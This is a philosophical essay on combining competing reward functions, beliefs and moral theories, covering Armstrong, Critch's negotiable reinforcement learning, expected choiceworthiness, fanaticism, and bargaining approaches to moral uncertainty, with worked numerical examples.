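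This dispute is partly about words, but it is also about whether a fair division of prospects still binds the party who turns out to lose by it. Alice benefits from the plan if the offer fails. If she and Bob made the plan together, he agreed to it when he had an 80 per cent chance of California, and his consent is a good reason to keep to it. But if they never discussed it, he can reasonably ask why he should give up Boston for a hypothetical deal.

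### Agreement before the weights are known

In his 2019 post *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong also appeals to what a losing party would have agreed to earlier, but he uses the idea to defend the sum. The robot in the post assigns a probability of 50.1 per cent to a reward function that gives a point for each turn on the left square, and 49.9 per cent to one that gives a point for each turn on the right. It can't learn more, so it maximises the weighted sum by staying on the left.

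Armstrong argues that this policy has the highest expected value by the standard of the right function, before anyone knows which function will get the higher probability. If each function is equally likely to be the heavier one, a policy that gives every turn to the heavier function gives each of them half of the turns in expectation. If the robot keeps walking back and forth, it spends half its time on the square between the two, and each function gets only a quarter of the turns.

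Walking back and forth is a weak alternative to winner-takes-all, however, because the robot could instead spend the first half of a long period on one square and then cross over, losing only one turn. Over 1,001 turns, each function would then get 500, while winner-takes-all gives each an expected 500.5. Armstrong points out that giving the lighter function everything would have the same expected value as giving the heavier one everything, because it isn't known in advance which function will be heavier. So the argument shows that concentrating on one function is acceptable under these conditions, but it gives no reason to choose the one with the higher probability.

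The case for winner-takes-all is stronger if one component sometimes gains more per unit than another. Suppose two components share 100 units, and one of them, chosen at random, gains 1.2 per unit while the other gains 1. An even split gives each an expected gain of 55. Giving everything to whichever component gains more per unit gives each a 50% chance of gaining 120, or an expected gain of 60. Both should accept this arrangement in advance, even though one of them will receive nothing.

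In a harsher version of Armstrong's example, the best square for one function gives it 1.5 points per turn and lowers the other's score by 0.1. If each function is equally likely to be the one that gains, each one's expected gain is 0.7 points per turn, so the arrangement is acceptable in advance. But the function that loses ends up worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

Armstrong doesn't regard this as a general defence of maximising one's best guess about what people want. He sets four conditions:

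- The robot has to maximise the probability-weighted sum of the reward functions, not just the single most probable function, since an action that serves several functions may be better.
- The ideal reward function has to be among the candidates, with no penalty that systematically lowers its probability.
- The functions need comparable scales, or the robot will put its effort into whichever is easiest to increase.
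- If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the robot's version of it must have them too.

He considers the second condition the hardest to meet, because human values are complicated and a learning process that favours simple explanations will tend to give them a low probability. Suppose the ideal function has only a 10 per cent chance of being the heavier of two. Over 1,001 turns, its expected utility is about 100 under winner-takes-all and 500 if the robot divides its time, so winner-takes-all is much worse when judged in advance by that function. A commenter added that a robot able to gather evidence about the right function should usually do so before committing to one.

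In the 100-unit example, A knows that it has nine tenths of the weight but may not yet know how much B will gain from each unit. Suppose B has a 5 per cent chance of gaining 10 per unit and a 95 per cent chance of gaining 1. Before they find out which, A and B can agree either to divide the resource 90 to 10 or to maximise the weighted sum, with weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

| Rule | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
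|---|---|---|
| Divide the resource 90 to 10 | 90 | 14.5 |
| Maximise the weighted sum | 95 | 50 |

Both do better in expectation by maximising the sum. If B turns out to gain 10 per unit, A gets nothing, but it has lost a gamble that it had good reason to take. A would refuse to maximise the sum if the chance of that yield were above 10 per cent, or if it already knew that the yield was 10. The final allocation is the same whether A took the gamble or somebody imposed the weights on it, so we can't tell from the allocation alone whether A has a complaint.

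### Parties with different beliefs

Dai also described two AIs that want the same thing but, unlike the parties so far, disagree about the probabilities. They find a safe with a combination lock, and each attempt to open it costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind.

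If the two AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9·3 = 2.7, which is better than the 2 from keeping the money. If they merge into an AI that averages their beliefs, it gives each guess a probability of 0.45. An attempt is then worth only 0.45·3 = 1.35, so the merged AI keeps the money. Both original AIs can foresee this and refuse to merge.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, shows what a shared machine has to do instead. His two players each judge the machine's policy by their own beliefs, and he asks which policies are Pareto optimal by that standard. At every step, such a policy maximises

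w1·P1·E1[u1] + w2·P2·E2[u2]

Here P1 is the probability that player 1's original beliefs gave to the machine's observations so far, given its actions, and E1[u1] is player 1's expected utility under those beliefs, updated on the same observations. P2 and E2[u2] are the corresponding quantities for player 2. The machine uses each player's beliefs separately, never averaging them, and multiplies player 1's original weight by P1 and player 2's by P2, so priority moves towards whichever player predicts better.

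Critch illustrates this with a cake that a robot can give to Alice, give to Bob or cut in half. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9·30 = 27, whereas half a cake is worth 20 to each. Alice gets the whole cake when her weight is above two thirds, and with equal initial weights, a red cake raises her weight to 0.9. Critch proves that with any fixed weights, at least one player would expect less than 27.

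The shift can overturn a large initial advantage. Suppose Alice starts with a weight of 0.9 and Bob with 0.1, and the machine then observes something that Bob's beliefs made 20 times as probable as Alice's did. The ratio of the weights becomes

0.9·1 : 0.1·20 = 0.9 : 2

which is 0.31 for Alice and 0.69 for Bob when rescaled to sum to 1. Since Bob is now above two thirds, the robot gives him the whole cake. Alice gets nothing although she began with nine tenths of the weight.

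She might have agreed to this if, for example, she gave the event a probability of 4 per cent and Bob gave it 80 per cent.

| | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice's new weight | Bob's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| The event does not happen | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Based on their own beliefs, Alice expects her weight to rise on average from 0.9 to 0.95, and Bob expects his to rise on average from 0.1 to 0.56. Each thinks the other is making a bad bet, and both sign. When the event happens, Alice loses a bet she accepted knowing the risk.

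Alice's consent is less convincing if Bob knew something that she didn't. Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. If Alice learns that Bob has already seen relevant evidence, she will want to revise her own beliefs or trade some of her weight for the information before she agrees.

Critch's result also does not determine the initial weights. A machine that ignores one player completely is Pareto optimal too, and he notes that two nations would hardly agree to build it. Each would compare the proposed policy with its best alternative, such as building a machine of its own. The players might also exaggerate the value of their alternatives to get more weight.

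Mathematically, the shifting weights behave like probabilities. Critch shows that the machine acts as if one of the two players is right about the facts and also has the correct utility function, but it doesn't know which player. He calls this reading somewhat unnatural, because being right about the colour of a cake doesn't make anyone's wishes more important. But he suggests that a person who combined several outlooks in this way might feel she was discovering the answer to a moral question as the weights shifted.

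## Moral uncertainty, where the weights are degrees of belief

Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true can weight each theory by her credence in it, meaning how probable she thinks it is. Under the most popular account of moral uncertainty, a theory that she considers 99 per cent likely to be false can settle the decision, even though it should presumably have little influence on what she does.

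### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

An act's choiceworthiness on a given theory is the strength of the reasons for doing it if that theory is true. To find its expected choiceworthiness, the chooser multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in the theory and adds the results:

EC = p1·c1 + p2·c2 + ... + pn·cn

This is the weighted sum W with credences as weights, and she does whatever makes it largest. The main argument for the rule is that expected utility theory deals with uncertainty about facts in the same way.

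In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with the money. She has 40 per cent credence in an impartial theory that favours the most effective charity and 60 per cent in a theory that puts close family first.

| Recipient | Impartial theory | Family theory | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
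| Malaria charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
| Family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

The charity has a much higher weighted sum, although she thinks it is probably the wrong choice. Only 20 units are at stake on the family theory, compared with 990 on the impartial one.

This sensitivity to stakes is often welcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60 per cent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent that it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, it seems sensible not to eat it. Under the rival rule of following the most probable theory, she would eat it. That rule's result also depends on how she counts theories. If her 60 per cent is split equally between two versions of consequentialism, the theory with 40 per cent becomes the most probable.

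### When 1 per cent outweighs 99

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a donor choosing between reducing poverty and reducing the risk of human extinction. On a person-affecting view, morality is about making people happy and not about making happy people, so poverty comes first. On total utilitarianism, money does hundreds of times more good against extinction. Suppose that the factor is 300, that a pound spent on poverty counts as 1 on both theories, and that a pound spent against extinction counts as 0 on the person-affecting view. If the donor has 99 per cent credence in that view, the expected values per pound are

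poverty: 0.99·1 + 0.01·1 = 1

extinction: 0.99·0 + 0.01·300 = 3

All the money goes towards preventing extinction. This allocation is the worst possible result according to the theory she is almost sure is true. The money would go to poverty relief only if her credence in total utilitarianism fell below one in 300.

The factor could be much larger. MacAskill and colleagues compare the 7 billion people alive when they wrote with the tens of trillions they expect in the future. They conclude that if a present life has the same value on both theories, total utilitarianism will prevail in almost any decision that affects the long term, even for someone with very little credence in it.

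Critics call this fanaticism. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) defines a decision theory as fanatical if, for any certain gain and any probability above zero, however small, it ranks that probability of a sufficiently larger gain higher. A standard illustration is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises you an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. You hardly believe him, but if the promised reward is large enough, a fanatical theory still ranks handing over the wallet above keeping it.

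Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. There are about 10^19 insects, or roughly a billion for every person. (The paper gives the ratio as 11 to 12 orders of magnitude, which doesn't fit its own figure for the number of insects.) Even at a one-in-a-million chance that they can suffer, the expected number of insects that can suffer is about a thousand times the number of people, so she devotes nearly all her time and money to insects. But whether insects can suffer is largely a question of fact, so anyone who maximises expected value may have the same problem even if they are certain about ethics.

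### The analogy with ordinary risk

MacAskill and colleagues base their defence on this parallel. Before the first atomic test, Edward Teller suggested that the blast might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. That possibility outweighed everything else in the decision until physicists had done extensive calculations. Nobody would have inferred that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed. They argue that, likewise, a theory's stakes don't shrink because the theory is improbable. They agree that pursuing acts with almost no chance of doing good is worrying, but they regard this as a problem for decision theory in general. They expect the best solution for ordinary risk to work for moral uncertainty too.

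Teller's case supports taking unlikely disasters seriously, but it is less useful for deciding what to do when the doubt can't be removed. The physicists could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn, but no calculation will reduce a 1 per cent credence in total utilitarianism to zero.

Fanaticism is also hard to avoid in every case. According to *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, doing so requires giving up at least one of three plausible principles: that preferences don't run in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be made better or worse. Barrett takes the other side, arguing that common sense requires a more moderate view.

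Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that solutions for ordinary risk also work for moral uncertainty. One such solution is to put an upper limit on utility. If nothing can be worth more than 1,000 to you, a one-in-a-million chance of anything is worth at most 0.001. But total utilitarianism has no upper limit, because each additional happy person adds as much value as the one before. You might find a version with a limit more plausible, but that is a different theory, and any credence you keep in the unlimited version lets it dominate the sum when enough lives are at stake. Suppose you have 99 per cent credence in a version with a limit of 1,000 and 1 per cent in the unlimited one. The limited version can contribute at most 990 to the sum, while ten million happy lives, each worth 1, contribute 100,000 through the unlimited one.

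Makins proposes that the sum use how much the chooser would desire an act if each theory were true, instead of the act's value according to that theory. Few people would want to save a billion lives a billion times as much as they would want to save one, so this may limit the influence of high-stakes theories. It does not limit that influence for someone whose desires grow in proportion to the stakes.

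### Normalising the stakes

Another reply is to normalise the theories to a common scale. If two theories rank two options in opposite orders, range normalisation assigns 1 to the higher-ranked option under each theory and 0 to the other. With credences of 99 and 1 per cent, the option ranked higher by the more credible theory then scores 0.99, and the other scores 0.01.

Baker objects that normalisation makes the rule insensitive to stakes. If a slightly better taste counts as a reason on the permissive theory, eating the meat scores 0.6 and leaving it scores 0.4. The rule then favours eating it, even though the chooser risks doing something as bad as cannibalism for a small gain in taste. Broad normalisation would preserve some of the difference in stakes, but an unlikely theory could then again determine the choice wherever its range is unusually large.

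MacAskill and colleagues reject normalisation as a general account of how theories compare. They imagine someone who has always valued her family more than strangers and now becomes a utilitarian. She might conclude that her family matters no more than strangers do, or that strangers matter as much as her family always has. Both versions rank every act and every gamble in the same way, so normalisation can't distinguish them. But more is at stake on the second version, and she has reason to give it more influence when she also has credence in a non-utilitarian theory. MacAskill and colleagues accept that when theories are comparable in this way, the one with higher stakes may outweigh the others.

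### Dividing the budget by credence

Under Proportionality, a theory with 1 per cent credence directs 1 per cent of the chooser's resources, whatever its stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues contrast this with expected choiceworthiness in the case of Jane, who is torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d per cent of her fortune to deworming, its expected choiceworthiness is

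0.6·(100 + 4d) + 0.4·(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

which is highest when d is 100. The whole fortune then goes to deworming. On the soup-kitchen theory this is worth 100, the lowest possible value, when it could have been worth 500.

Proportionality recommends a split of 60 to 40. This split is worth 340 on the deworming theory and 260 on the soup-kitchen theory, and it lowers expected choiceworthiness from 340 to 308. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it intuitively right and note that philanthropists already use something like it to distribute billions of dollars. That practice isn't strong evidence for the principle because, as Plant observes, a donor who is certain of one theory may also spread her money as the best opportunities in each field run out.

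Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that Jane's case is favourable to splitting, because neither charity helps or hinders the other and both theories rank this among the most important decisions she will face. They also describe three cases that cause difficulties.

In *Trolley*, you can save two strangers from a runaway trolley only by pushing George into its path. You have 10 per cent credence in a theory that favours pushing him and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. The case has no resource that you could divide between the two theories. Even if you could dangle George's legs over the track and save one stranger, this would fully violate his rights rather than violate them by a tenth.

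*Mining Safari* is the case of the flooding quarry, where following Proportionality to the letter means dividing the bricks and killing every animal.

In *Procreation*, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, on which it is wrong to create people and which therefore favours contraception. If she funds both equally, they cancel out. A malaria charity would do some good on either theory. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues value the result as follows:

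total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Suppose each theory has a representative who controls half the money. The table gives the value on total utilitarianism first.

| | Anti-natalist funds contraception | Anti-natalist funds malaria charity |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian funds fertility | 0, 0 | 6.5, −3.5 |
| Utilitarian funds malaria charity | −3.5, 6.5 | 3, 3 |

Each representative does better by funding its own programme, whatever the other does. Both therefore end with 0, although they could have had 3. They need a binding agreement, because knowing each other's preferences isn't enough.

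### A market for moral theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues respond by splitting the resources among the representatives in proportion to credence and then letting them trade. The default point is the outcome if each representative spends its share without a deal. If some contract would benefit them all, they adopt the contract with the largest Nash product, in which every representative has the same exponent.

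Jane's two representatives in the original case have nothing to trade, so her money is still split 60 to 40. In *Procreation*, the default is (0, 0), and the product is

(10f − 10c + 3m)·(−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100·(f − c)²

This is largest when m is 1, so all the money goes to the malaria charity, as the authors think it should.

At equal credence, maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer, because the fertility and contraception terms cancel and leave 3m. The two rules differ if Jane has 70 per cent credence in total utilitarianism. Expected choiceworthiness is then 4 for fertility and 3 for malaria, so all the money goes to the fertility programme. In the market, the default is a 70–30 split between fertility and contraception, worth 4 to the utilitarian representative and −4 to the other. The utilitarian representative would refuse to put all the money into malaria,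 which is worth only 3. But both representatives gain under the Nash solution, which gives about 34 per cent to fertility and 66 per cent to malaria, for values of about 5.4 and −1.4.

For indivisible choices such as *Trolley*, the authors replace shares of money with a lottery that selects one representative as a "random dictator". The representatives can agree beforehand on what the winner will do. In *Trolley* their aims are directly opposed, so they make no deal, and you push George with a probability of 10 per cent. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

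They therefore offer a second version, in which you do whatever the lottery would most probably have selected. This protects George, but in a choice between two opposed options the majority view always wins, so a theory with 49 per cent credence has no influence, however much is at stake on it. Removing the lottery also removes the guaranteed share.

### Giraffes, canaries and units

*Mining Safari* makes it possible to compare the rules on a single set of numbers. At equal credence, and with (0, 0) as the default, the options have these values:

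| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Weighted sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A (saves the giraffes) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B (saves the canaries) | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 | 12 | 11.3 |
| Block both partially | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking shaft B maximises the weighted sum but loses all the giraffes. The Nash product is highest when neither shaft is blocked, and no lottery between the options gives a higher product.

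Kaczmarek and colleagues also recommend blocking neither, but they start from a different default. If the representatives make no deal, a coin toss decides between shafts A and B, which is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither is worth 16 and 8, so both accept it, as they would at any credence in Singer's view between 40 and 60 per cent. At 80 per cent, Singer's representative would expect 18 without a deal and would turn down 16.

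The disagreement between the sum and the product here depends on the exact values assigned. If blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, which matches the number of survivors in the story, its weighted sum is 13.5 and it ranks first under both rules.

The weighted sum also depends on the choice of units. The table gives a giraffe's life a value of 1 on both views, which makes a canary's worth a quarter on Kagan's. One could equally give a canary's life a value of 1 on both views, which would make a giraffe's worth 4 on Kagan's. With the table's other numbers unchanged, Kagan's column becomes 40, 20, 32 and 0, and the weighted sums become 25, 20, 24 and 0, so blocking shaft A now has the highest sum. The change of units doubles every option's Nash product, so their order stays the same, and blocking neither shaft has the highest product on both scales.

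Bargaining avoids comparisons between theories, but each theory still needs its own numerical scale. The Ten Commandments, Makins's example, don't specify how much worse one violation is than another, so neither rule can take account of them.

### How far bargaining limits fanaticism

Multiplying all of a theory's stakes by a million doesn't change which outcome maximises the Nash product, so it gives the theory no extra influence. For this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism, but not immune. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent credence assigns 1 and 0 to two options, and a theory with 1 per cent assigns 0 and 1. If the default is (0, 0), the result is a lottery with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the first option. If the default is (−100, 0), the second option wins outright, because the more probable theory would lose so much without an agreement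 that its representative accepts the option it ranks lower. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether real cases have such defaults, and whether fanaticism is a fault.

Plant argues that dividing resources by credence limits the influence of fanatical theories, because each controls so little. This holds only if a theory's representative can't do much damage with its share. In an example with a budget of 100 units, a theory with 99 per cent credence gains 1 for each unit spent on its own project. A theory with 1 per cent credence gains 1 per unit from a project that reduces the probable theory's value by 50 per unit, or 0.5 per unit from a harmless project. Without a deal, the values are 49 for the probable theory and 1 for the other. The Nash solution spends 26.5 units on the harmless project, which raises the values to 73.5 and 13.25. The theory with 1 per cent credence directs more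 than a quarter of the budget because the other representative gives up resources to prevent the harm.

Bargaining more clearly succeeds in limiting how much morality demands. In a different story from *Trolley*, George can buy his dream car or give the money to a malaria charity. He is confident in common-sense morality, which permits either, but has a little credence in Singer's view that keeping the money is seriously wrong. If common-sense morality ranks the two options equally, maximising expected choiceworthiness requires him to give everything, however small that credence is. In the market, the common-sense representative has no reason either to keep its share or to give it up, so George may give everything or only the share that corresponds to his credence in Singer's view. Maximising expected choiceworthiness here sacrifices George's own interests, which were never a component of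 the sum.

### Irrelevant options and grouped choices

An option that nobody would choose can change the Nash solution by moving the default point, as (−900, 0) did in the running example. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and is torn between utilitarianism for all species and utilitarianism for humans only. Here they are with equal credence:

| Application | All species | Humans only |
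|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiments, the two theories' worst values are 10 and 0. With these as the default, the disease project has the largest Nash product, because its gains are 5 and 9 while the other two projects each leave one theory with no gain. Including the rat experiments, which Abdullah would reject immediately, moves the default to (−50, 0). The products of the gains are then 60·10 = 600 for cash and 65·9 = 585 for the disease project, so Abdullah funds cash instead of the disease project.

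Maximising expected choiceworthiness with range normalisation leads to the same switch, from the disease project to cash. In both cases, the remedy is to consider only options on the Pareto frontier when setting the default or the scale. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore count the two approaches as roughly equal on this point.

They see a greater difference in how decisions are grouped. The Nash product can favour different acts when the chooser takes several decisions together, whereas a sum on a fixed scale cannot. In their example, Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She splits her belief equally between total utilitarianism, which treats the donation as far more important, and common-sense morality, which treats the killing as far more important. If she takes the decisions separately, the Nash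 solution is to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, it is to let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. This is worth 9 out of 10 on each theory, while two coin tosses are worth 0 on average.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about both matters at once, so she should. This gives the right answer for Jenny, but it makes what someone ought to do depend on how far ahead she can plan. It also doesn't help when the second choice comes as a surprise. They add that expected choiceworthiness has the same weakness if the chooser normalises the theories separately for each decision. For Jenny, each decision would then be a tie.

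Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's doubt about tossing a coin to allocate a charitable budget also applies to other gambles. Under the Nash product, an act that will turn out either very well or disastrously on every theory can rank as high as one that is certain to be moderately good on every theory.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one normalised version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of how it handles grouping and gambles. They thought bargaining's resistance to fanaticism was the best reason to disagree. In 2022, Plant tentatively preferred bargaining because it gave plausible results across a range of cases. In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt dropped their preference and called the comparison an open question.
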